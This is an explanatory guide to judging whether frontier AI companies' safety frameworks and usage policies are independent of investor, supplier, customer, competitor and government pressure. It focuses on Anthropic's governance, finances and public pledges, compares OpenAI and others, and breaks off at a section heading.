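# How to judge whether an AI company's safety policy is independent of commercial and political pressure

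## What it means for a safety policy to be independent

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules on which dangers they test for, when they hold a model back, and what customers may do with their models. Most of these rules are voluntary. The companies write and interpret them, and can change them. The same companies have investors who expect a return, very large computing bills and close rivals, and governments both buy from them and regulate them.

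Some companies make a claim of independence, which is a statement that no named commercial or political pressure caused a safety policy or a change to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an unusually broad one on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. He promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Judging this promise requires knowing which policies it covers, what counts as pressure, and what an outsider would observe if it were false.

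### Safety frameworks and usage policies

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It also reports that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

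Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is a safety framework built around a table of capability thresholds. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections for such models, which include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. It also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead with them.

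A usage policy is a separate document that sets rules for what customers may do. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for instance, Anthropic announced a change meant to prevent new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. A customer with a forbidden use in mind has reason to want the usage policy loosened. The framework binds the company itself and can delay a release, so the company has reason to loosen it when a rival launches.

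The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the framework, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that can elect a majority of the board. For decisions about particular models, staff experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board and the Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers create anyway.

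The Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework and settles questions about how to interpret it. These rules don't cover who may change the usage policy. The arrangement matters because the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue, is also one of the two people who apply the framework day to day.

### Where pressure comes from

Pressure is a gain or loss to the company that an investor, supplier, customer, competitor or government can cause. It counts as pressure if the company's leaders can foresee it, even if nobody makes a threat.

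Investors are the most visible source of pressure. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering and another $26 billion privately. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complained that the company seems to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. If so, investors influence the company mainly through its share price. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the price will react when safety decisions hurt profits, and that investors will then have reasons to pressure the company. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of the stock, so a fall in the price also affects the people who make and carry out those decisions.

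Cloud and chip suppliers can ration or raise the price of the computing capacity a company needs to train models and run them for customers. Long contracts for capacity add a second pressure, since the company must pay whether or not it has a new product to sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and committed infrastructure spending of $900.9 billion, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rapid growth would shorten that period considerably, but such growth depends on releasing models.

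Large customers can leave or make a contract conditional on an exception to the rules. Competitors exert pressure without asking for anything, because when they release a model, the company that waited loses sales. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

Governments can put pressure on a company as buyers, by awarding or withdrawing contracts, and as regulators, by legislating, investigating and suing. A safeguard that exists only because a statute requires it depends on the government that passed the statute. An honest account of the policy should include that dependence, even though few people would accuse a company of "bending" because it obeyed a statute.

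### A counterfactual definition

A policy is independent of a pressure to the degree that the company would have adopted it in the same form and at the same time without that pressure. Suppose a company announces in March that it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, and that a large customer had asked for such a rule in January. If the company would have announced the same rule in March without the request, the rule is fully independent of the customer. If it would have waited until September, the customer changed only the date. If it would have required testing only by its own staff, the customer changed the substance of the rule.

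The definition is relative to a particular pressure. A policy can be independent of investors but depend heavily on competitors, so calling it "independent" is incomplete without naming the pressure. The definition also has to specify what "without that pressure" means. An AI company with no customers at all would be a different organisation, so asking what its policy would have been is not useful. It is more useful to consider the same company, with the same customers, in a year when the customer in question did not make its request.

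Asking whether a rule would change if one pressure were removed can mislead when pressures duplicate one another. Suppose a customer and a regulator both demand a rule, and either demand would have been enough. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so the rule looks independent of both. The remedy is to consider removing related pressures together, which is why the broad classes "business" and "political" have some use.

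The other difficulty is that a company may change a policy because of pressure it expects but has not yet faced, which leaves no demand, meeting or letter for an investigator to find. By Anthropic's own account, for example, expected competition shaped the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The company attributes the rewrite to a "collective action problem" among developers, in which a company that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace, and it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

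That example also shows that a policy can be dependent without being dishonest. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one. Anthropic named competition as its reason, so the rewriting depended on competitors, but on that point the company offered no pretext. A chief executive may also sincerely believe that safety alone decided a matter and be wrong, since people are bad at judging what they would have done in other circumstances. Sincerity is therefore weak evidence of independence. Nobody can observe what the company would have decided without the pressure, so an outsider has to infer it from timing, documents, the handling of similar cases and what the company gave up.

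### Origin, content and application

A safety policy can be independent in its origin, its content, or its application. Origin concerns why the company adopted or changed the policy, content concerns what the policy requires, and application concerns whether the company follows it when doing so means giving something up.

Suppose a developer has no plans to publish rules on models that can carry out cyberattacks until its largest client, a bank, refuses to renew its contract without them. The developer's security team writes the rules and sets the thresholds where it had long wanted them, and the bank does not comment on the draft. A year later, a new model crosses a threshold in the same week that a rival launches a competing product. The developer holds its model back for ten weeks and loses several clients. The policy is not independent in origin, because it would not have existed without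 the bank, but it is independent in content and application.

A second developer might have founders who wrote a strict framework before they had any customers. When the rival launches, the chief executive rules that the threshold "does not really apply" to the company's new model, and the company releases it on schedule. Commercial pressure affected how the framework was applied, even though it had no part in how the framework was written. An announcement about the founders' motives would be true, but a customer or regulator could learn very little from it about what the company will do next.

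A single page of a safety policy can mix commitments that depend on competitors with commitments that don't. Anthropic's framework lists plans that the company expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does", so their content is, as written, independent of rivals. It separates these plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic has also adopted some commitments that depend on rivals by design, since they apply only under stated conditions about its competitors.

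Evidence that a policy is independent in one sense does not show that it is independent in the others. The policy's date and drafting record are evidence about its origin. Comparing the text with what the company's own specialists advised gives evidence about its content. Only the company's conduct gives evidence about how it applies the policy. One example of such conduct is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model for four months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports this decision among the choices that Amodei cites in the company's defence.

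### Why independence is not the same as quality

Pressure can improve a safety policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a deliberate use of it. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If this account is right, some safeguards at rival companies exist because of competition for staff, so they fail the test of origin even though they benefit the public.

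This testimony comes from an interested party and includes no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found the mechanism plausible and usually beneficial, with the reservation that candidates may cite the practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the other company a false idea of how much recruits care.

Outside events may also have shaped safety policy at OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls after the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's engineers might have wanted those controls whatever outsiders thought, or the prospect of lawsuits and lost customers might have decided it. The reason determines whether the controls were independent in origin, but it does not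 affect how well they keep intruders out.

An independent policy can also be weak. A founder who controls the company, believes the risks are small and ignores everyone else will produce lenient rules without any influence from investors or ministers. Mowshowitz calls the standard to which Anthropic wants to bring the industry "woefully inadequate". That criticism could be correct even if Anthropic's safety staff wrote its entire framework. Mowshowitz also observes that the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force it into the right choice or the wrong one.

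Independence matters chiefly because it helps predict what will happen to a policy when circumstances change. A company that adopted a strong safeguard to please customers loses that reason to keep it if they come to prefer speed. Someone who relies on a policy for years, as a regulator or a hospital might, needs to know both how good the rules are and why the company keeps them.

### Restating a pledge so that it can fail

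Webindia123's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic will not bend to business, political pressure* (2026) reports the Nasdaq pledge and the sentence before it, in which Amodei said that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Almost nothing could contradict this as worded, because Anthropic decides how long is necessary and how much confidence is enough. Whether it released a model in February or in June, it could say that it had taken as long as necessary.

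The pledge to resist "political pressure" also cannot cover every political demand, because eleven days later Amodei himself proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the speed of AI development. The sensible reading is that Anthropic is promising only not to loosen its safeguards or speed up development because a business partner or a government wants it to. On that reading, the pledge is mostly about how Anthropic applies its policy.

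In comments to Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, asked the whole AI industry for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A vague promise comes closer to this when someone specifies in advance a decision, a date and an observation that would count as failure.

Anthropic already holds one part of its work to public goals, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it hopes will act as a "forcing function" on its own departments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. By 1 January 2027, the method had to at least match the combined results of everyone in Anthropic's reward programme. Anthropic reported meeting the goal on 6 October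 2026. It judged the result itself, which is a weakness, but the goal was public and the company could have missed it.

The pledge can be examined in the same way, starting with what Anthropic has since announced. Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the delay was mainly to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models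 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next one is due by the end of February under the six-month limit. The framework's web page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

| Prediction, if the pledge is true | Check by | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model starts no earlier than January 2027, and Anthropic describes the higher standard it has met. | 31 March 2027 | Staff, evaluators or a later Risk Report place the start in December 2026, or training starts and Anthropic does not describe the standard. |
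| Anthropic puts no new advanced model on general release before publishing what it has improved in its safeguards since 30 November 2026. | 30 June 2027 | A general release without such an account, above all within two weeks of a rival's launch. |
| Anthropic publishes another Risk Report on time. | 28 February 2027 | No report, or a report that omits a model already on public release at its coverage date. |
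| If a later version of the framework loosens a safeguard, the reason for the change appears in something Anthropic published before the relevant pressure arose. | 31 December 2027 | A loosening that suits a large customer or answers a rival's move, with a safety reason that first appears alongside the change. |
| If a government publicly demands a looser usage policy or a faster release, Anthropic keeps its position for at least six months. | 30 November 2027 | A change in the demanded direction within six months, or the discovery of an unannounced exception. |

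Anthropic has committed to the Risk Report schedule and announced the January date. Most of these deadlines, though, are a reader's choice, so missing one would be evidence about the pledge but would not break a promise.

Some of the predictions are also stronger tests of independence than others. A company that gives way to its investors would probably still publish its Risk Report on time, because publishing requires little sacrifice. Publishing on time is therefore weak evidence of independence, while failing to do so would be stronger evidence against it. The release prediction is a better test because waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when a rival launches. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he considers six weeks a very substantial delay. The pretraining prediction is harder to check because outsiders cannot see a training run begin.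 They would depend on employees or on the embedded evaluators, outside testers with employee-like access who have begun work at the company.

A new version of the framework proves nothing by itself. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Readers have to decide beforehand what counts as loosening, which can be difficult. The July version requires Anthropic to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while the previous version required sharing them with all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic says it made the change because it needs to compartmentalise sensitive information as the company grows. Readers will disagree about whether to count this as better security or as a loss of potential whistleblowers.

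The last two predictions can also come true because nobody tested Anthropic's position. If no official makes a demand and no large customer wants an exception in 2027, opinions of the pledge should stay roughly the same.

### The same exercise for OpenAI

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is less explicit. NPR reported that Altman, speaking at the DealBook Summit in the week of Anthropic's listing, called the race between developers "a bad thing" and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". He did not say that OpenAI resists pressure, nor did he promise that it would be more cautious. But a listener would naturally infer that OpenAI will act more cautiously even though competition rewards speed, so that is the claim worth testing. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the plan, so it may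 still face pressure from public investors later.

Four predictions would give that claim some content:

- By 30 June 2027, OpenAI discloses at least one delay to training or release that it chose on safety grounds, with its length and the reason. It would count against the claim if every slowdown OpenAI disclosed by then had followed an incident, a lawsuit or an official order.
- Through 31 December 2027, OpenAI publishes safety test results for each new flagship model no later than the day of release. A flagship launch with the results missing or late would count against it, and more heavily if the launch came just before a share offering.
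- Over the same period, outside evaluators get at least as much time with each flagship model before release as they had in 2026. Reports from evaluators of shorter access would count against it.
- Over the same period, OpenAI does not relax its safety framework in response to a competitor's release. A revision that lowered a testing or safeguard requirement and cited rivals' conduct would count against it.

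The first of these conditions is the hardest for OpenAI to meet by accident. The August pause would not have met it, because the pause came after the Hugging Face hack. Amodei expressly denies that any safety or security incident prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is accurate, Anthropic has already done once what OpenAI would have to do for the prediction to come true.

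## Mapping who has leverage and who can overrule the policy

Before testing a claim of independence against events, an outsider needs two lists. The first shows who could harm the company over a safety policy they dislike, and how much. The second shows who can adopt the policy, amend it, waive it for a particular model, or overrule the people who wrote it. The lists overlap less than one might expect. Google, for instance, sells Anthropic computing capacity, funds it, owns part of it and competes with it, but Google's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary vote.

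### Listing the outside parties

An assessor can list what each party can give or take away, estimate the amount, and compare it with the company's revenue, cash or computing supply over the same period. It also helps to estimate how long the company would need to find a replacement. A sales team can replace most customers within months, but replacing a data centre takes much longer.

Anthropic is easier to examine than most private developers because it had to publish a registration statement, or S-1, before it could sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, with amendments in November. In the table below, the minimum cloud payments come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the funding terms come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The customer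 count comes from Hetzscholdt (2026), *Anthropic S-1*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the filing.

| Outside party | What it can give or withhold | Size |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | A contract, and other firms' willingness to deal with Anthropic | Up to $200 million over two years |
| Google | Cloud capacity and funding | Minimum payments of $121.3 billion for capacity; $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets |
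| Amazon | Cloud capacity and funding | Minimum payments of $110.0 billion for capacity |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | Minimum payments of $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | Chips, and credit to cover the rent on them | Notes of up to $42 billion |
| Customers | Revenue | More than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months |
| Public shareholders | New capital, and a higher or lower share price | $81.3 billion in the initial public offering |

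These amounts are not directly comparable, since some are annual and others cover many years. A reader would also need to know how much the biggest few customers spend, not just how many large customers there are, to judge whether any one of them could extract an exception to the usage policy.

### A worked example: the Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the Department of Defense agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The two sides fell out in the first quarter of 2026 over restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.555 billion in the second quarter. That leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter, when the dispute occurred.

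Over two years, the contract was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Comparing the whole $200 million with a single quarter's revenue would give 4.2 per cent, which is eight times too high. The 0.5 per cent is a maximum because the contract was for "up to" $200 million, and the department was not obliged to spend the full amount.

The same contract can matter far more to one company than to another. Google received one with the same ceiling, but it was worth less than 0.03 per cent of the quarterly revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which is more than $100 billion. Anthropic's share had fallen to about 0.15 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, only because the company had grown.

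A contract's value understates a government's leverage when the government can also deter other customers. The Pentagon's contract accounted for only 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so the threat of losing it gave the department little leverage. But when Anthropic would not drop its restrictions, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which gave defence contractors a reason to stop using its models. If the label drove away other customers who accounted for 0.5 per cent of revenue, it would do as much damage as the loss of the contract.

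A slightly fuller calculation includes both effects:

leverage = (D + p × S) / R

Here D is the revenue the party controls directly, S is the revenue from other customers it could deter, p is the proportion of S likely to be lost, and R is the company's total revenue, all over the same period. Suppose that firms with defence business supplied a tenth of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, or $473 million, and that a fifth of this was likely to be lost. The expected loss is then $25 million from the contract plus about $95 million from those firms, or 2.5 per cent of revenue. The tenth and the fifth are invented, but they show that the result depends much more on S and p than on the contract. An investigator should therefore put more effort into finding out which customers also sell to the government than into establishing the contract's exact value.

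The loss of a customer may also be better measured against operating income than against revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills for computing capacity stay fixed, so most of the revenue lost when a customer leaves comes out of profit. Anthropic's operating income in the second quarter was $974 million. Losing $120 million in revenue would have meant losing about 1 per cent of that quarter's revenue but 12 per cent of its operating income.

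The right measure of the pressure on Anthropic's leaders is the loss they could reasonably have expected at the time, because they had to decide before they could see the second quarter's results. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute, so the label did not ruin the company, but nobody knows how much higher revenue would have been without it.

### Dependence on cloud and chip suppliers

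In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid its computing suppliers roughly 180 times as much as it could have received from the Pentagon. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute costs came to about $9 billion, or 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $50 million over the same six months.

Anthropic's upcoming bills are even larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's $900.9 billion in compute commitments is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $17 billion would total about $68 billion. Anthropic therefore has to grow to cover these obligations from revenue, even before it pays its staff.

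Anthropic will probably grow, and it has a great deal of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter growth at 45 per cent and cash on hand at $131 billion. The company then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, on terms announced on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), adding roughly $79 billion before fees. Together these sums would cover nearly three years of obligations at the current rate with no revenue, though the obligations rise steeply before 2030. So a training delay of six weeks, or even six months, does not threaten Anthropic's survival. A developer with similar bills and little cash would be under far greater pressure to release on schedule, which a reader who looked only at its obligations would miss.

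Published totals for these commitments vary widely. Forlini (2026) reports up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. Sean counts only the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean's figure is the most useful for measuring pressure because a company can usually cut optional spending when sales fall short.

A large fixed bill does not by itself let a supplier dictate policy. The contracts bind both sides, and Sean points out that the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity. If Google dislikes a safeguard, it cannot double its price next month. Its leverage comes from what the contract leaves open, such as renewal, extra capacity or the conditions on new funding.

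Rijo found in the exhibits to the S-1 that milestones unlock money from Google and Amazon, and that some of Google's funding can depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model and revenue fell short of a target, it could lose funding even if nobody at Google had ever mentioned safety. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot calculate how close it is to missing one. The Broadcom notes let Anthropic postpone paying quarterly chip rent in cash, but they carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic takes them out during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

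Google and Amazon together account for 84 per cent of Anthropic's minimum cloud payments, so either would be hard to replace quickly. Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which would reduce its dependence on the cloud companies but add to the costs it has to recover.

The Pentagon attached a threat to a specific demand, and outsiders can date both. Compute bills give a company a financial reason to release sooner every quarter, without anyone demanding it. This pressure is much harder to trace in documents or a timeline, though far more money is involved.

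### Who can overrule Anthropic's policy

An evaluator can trace control of a policy by starting with the people who sign the release decision and asking, at each level up, who can replace them. At Anthropic, this leads from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board, which approves changes to the safety framework and can dismiss the chief executive. Control of the policy therefore depends on the directors' legal duties and on who elects them.

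Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its S-1, this means its directors are legally required to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the company's stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware's General Corporation Law makes this balancing duty easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, so someone injured by a model cannot use this provision. At a listed company, the stockholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

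Public benefit status protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does not require them to do so. Under this standard, a board could defend refusing to loosen a safeguard for a large customer, and in most cases it could also defend agreeing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* lists the status as something that could lead investors to value the shares less.

Delaware also requires a report to stockholders at least every two years on how the company has pursued its public benefit. Anthropic intends to publish one every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is more disclosure than the law requires, but the company still assesses its own progress.

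Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect directors to the board and remove them. The Trust has five seats for trustees, who choose their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Four of the trustee seats were filled in late October, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair is Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of the four became known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

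The trustees cannot rewrite the safety framework. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it. Replacing directors is a powerful remedy, but it is too slow to suit a dispute over whether a model should go on sale within days.

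In the S-1, Anthropic also promises the Trust a majority of the *authorised* board seats, but vacancies can leave it without a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-seat board before the share offering, with four seats belonging to the Trust. One of those four had been empty since May, leaving three Trust directors and three others. The chief executive could break a tie, so the person whom the board supervises would have decided any evenly split vote in that period. Anyone relying on the Trust's majority should therefore check for vacancies on the day of the decision.

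According to the same account, Anthropic's charter required it to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice is valuable because it lets the Trust's directors object while the decision is still open, which they normally can't do when Anthropic releases a model.

The S-1 gives one Class F share to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Public investors hold Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of that vote, however many are issued.

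The seven founders vote as a group, so four of them can decide the group's vote. If no majority forms, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, as Lichtenberg explains. Public investors would then matter a good deal, and so would Amodei's irrevocable right to vote the shares of two charities, which Rijo found in the exhibits. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. Until then, founders can name successors in a confidential ranked list, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Outsiders can form a view of the current founders, but they cannot judge successors whose names they don't know.

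**Employees and strategic partners.** Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters. Rijo notes that employees lose these shares if they join a rival. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Class N shares generally become voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. Two of the companies with the greatest financial leverage over Anthropic therefore have almost no formal power to change its policy.

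Taken together, the share classes lead to the following results in a conflict with the Trust:

- Public investors cannot overrule the Trust on their own, because the founders outvote them on general matters.
- Amazon and Google cannot do so with their Class N shares.
- The founders can fill the remaining board seats and carry general votes, but the Trust still chooses most of the directors.
- The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz.

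Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. For now, the Trust's power depends on the founders and employees not uniting against it.

### Whether the Trust is too weak to matter

Critics doubted the Trust long before the share offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The company had also not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could assemble the required majority, the Trust would be independent only as long as they agreed with it.

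The Trust's outside lawyers defended the override in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They argued that trustees who answer to nobody could do serious harm, so stockholders need some protection. They added that the required supermajority would increase over time, as the technology became more powerful. They also called the Trust a "modest experiment", which is fair, although they helped set it up and are not the most neutral judges of it.

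*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a more interesting defence of Anthropic's arrangement, from Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. They studied companies that let guardians of a social mission override investors. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors stopped the existing licensee in Israel from selling the company's ice cream, against the wishes of the parent company, Unilever. Boycotts and disinvestment followed, and Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, so the directors brought about the result they wanted to prevent. Fried thinks the threat of removal makes Anthropic's trustees more careful, and so makes the arrangement more likely to last.

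This may well be right, but it is an argument for the Trust's stability, not its independence. Fried expects the trustees to "back off" if investors strongly object to their plans. A Trust that did this could still win many smaller arguments about safety, but it would be least reliable when a safeguard was very expensive, which is when people outside the company would most want to rely on it.

Anthropic's S-1 includes the trust agreement as an exhibit, which answers part of the complaint about secrecy. More importantly, if Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the people who can overrule the Trust are now mainly founders and employees. They may care more about safety than Amazon or a pension fund does, but they also own a lot of stock. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80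 per cent of their holding. The structure therefore protects the company's policy quite well from investors' votes, but much less well from the founders' and employees' own concern about the share price.

### OpenAI

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its operating business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's Trust has less power because it selects only a majority of Anthropic's directors.

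The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge OpenAI's restructuring, and they agreed not to in return for several commitments. On safety and security matters, directors of the business may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require further precautions or halt a release, even when the safety framework would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

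On paper, OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against safety in every decision, and no committee of its Trust can stop a model. OpenAI also made its promises to public officials who can go to court over them. No outside official has comparable powers over the terms of Anthropic's Trust.

However, much depends on who holds the positions. Fried told Gioino that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business, and that Altman selected the current board. Directors who approve a launch for the company are unlikely to reverse that decision when they meet as directors of the Foundation. Two useful checks are therefore how many members of the safety committee have no role in the business and whether the committee has ever delayed a release. Fried also suspects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement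 if it stood in the way of a successful share offering. That prediction remains untested because the offering has been delayed.

OpenAI's history also shows that a map of formal powers is incomplete. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, then reversed the decision after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but it could influence the outcome by offering the staff jobs. Fried observes that the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats. For any company, the list of people who can overrule a policy should include those who could force a reversal by leaving, along with any outside party able to hire or supply them.

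The same consideration could work in favour of a policy at Anthropic. If many employees joined because of the company's safety commitments, a threat to resign would make those commitments harder to abandon. But they might not carry out the threat, especially while much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies have simpler structures. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no separate body to protect a public mission. Internal councils review its safety decisions, but their members work for the company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar majority at Meta and is also its chief executive, so he can approve a safety policy, waive it and outvote any shareholders who object.

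xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. Musk could keep a costly safeguard in the face of every other investor's opposition, or remove it overnight.

Founder control of this kind makes a company independent of shareholders' votes, and by that measure alone, Meta and xAI would do as well as Anthropic. But Anthropic and OpenAI have given some formal power to people whose task is to consider the public interest, and outsiders can watch whether those people use it.

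The table lists these powers as they apply to the safety framework. It leaves out a California rule, covering all five companies, that requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. Usage policies are generally easier to change because management can usually revise them without a board vote.

| Company | Who can change the safety framework | Who else must be told | Who can block the change or its effects |
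|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult | A majority of the board. The Trust can replace most directors, but founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. |
| OpenAI | Management, with advice from an internal safety group | The Foundation's safety and security committee; the two attorneys general if governance changes significantly | The committee can halt a release. The Foundation can replace any director. |
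| Google DeepMind | Management, with review by internal councils | Nobody outside Alphabet | Alphabet's senior management and board, whose members Page and Brin can elect |
| Meta | Management | Nobody outside Meta | Zuckerberg, as chief executive and controlling shareholder |
| xAI | Management | Nobody outside SpaceX | Musk, as chief executive and controlling shareholder of SpaceX |

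## Comparing versions of the policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023. OpenAI has published two, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was working on a replacement. If pressure from rivals or investors is gradually loosening a company's policy, the wording will probably show it eventually. Companies tend to present revisions as clarifications and critics tend to present them as retreats, so comparing the versions one commitment at a time gives a reader firmer evidence than either account.

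### Collecting and splitting the texts

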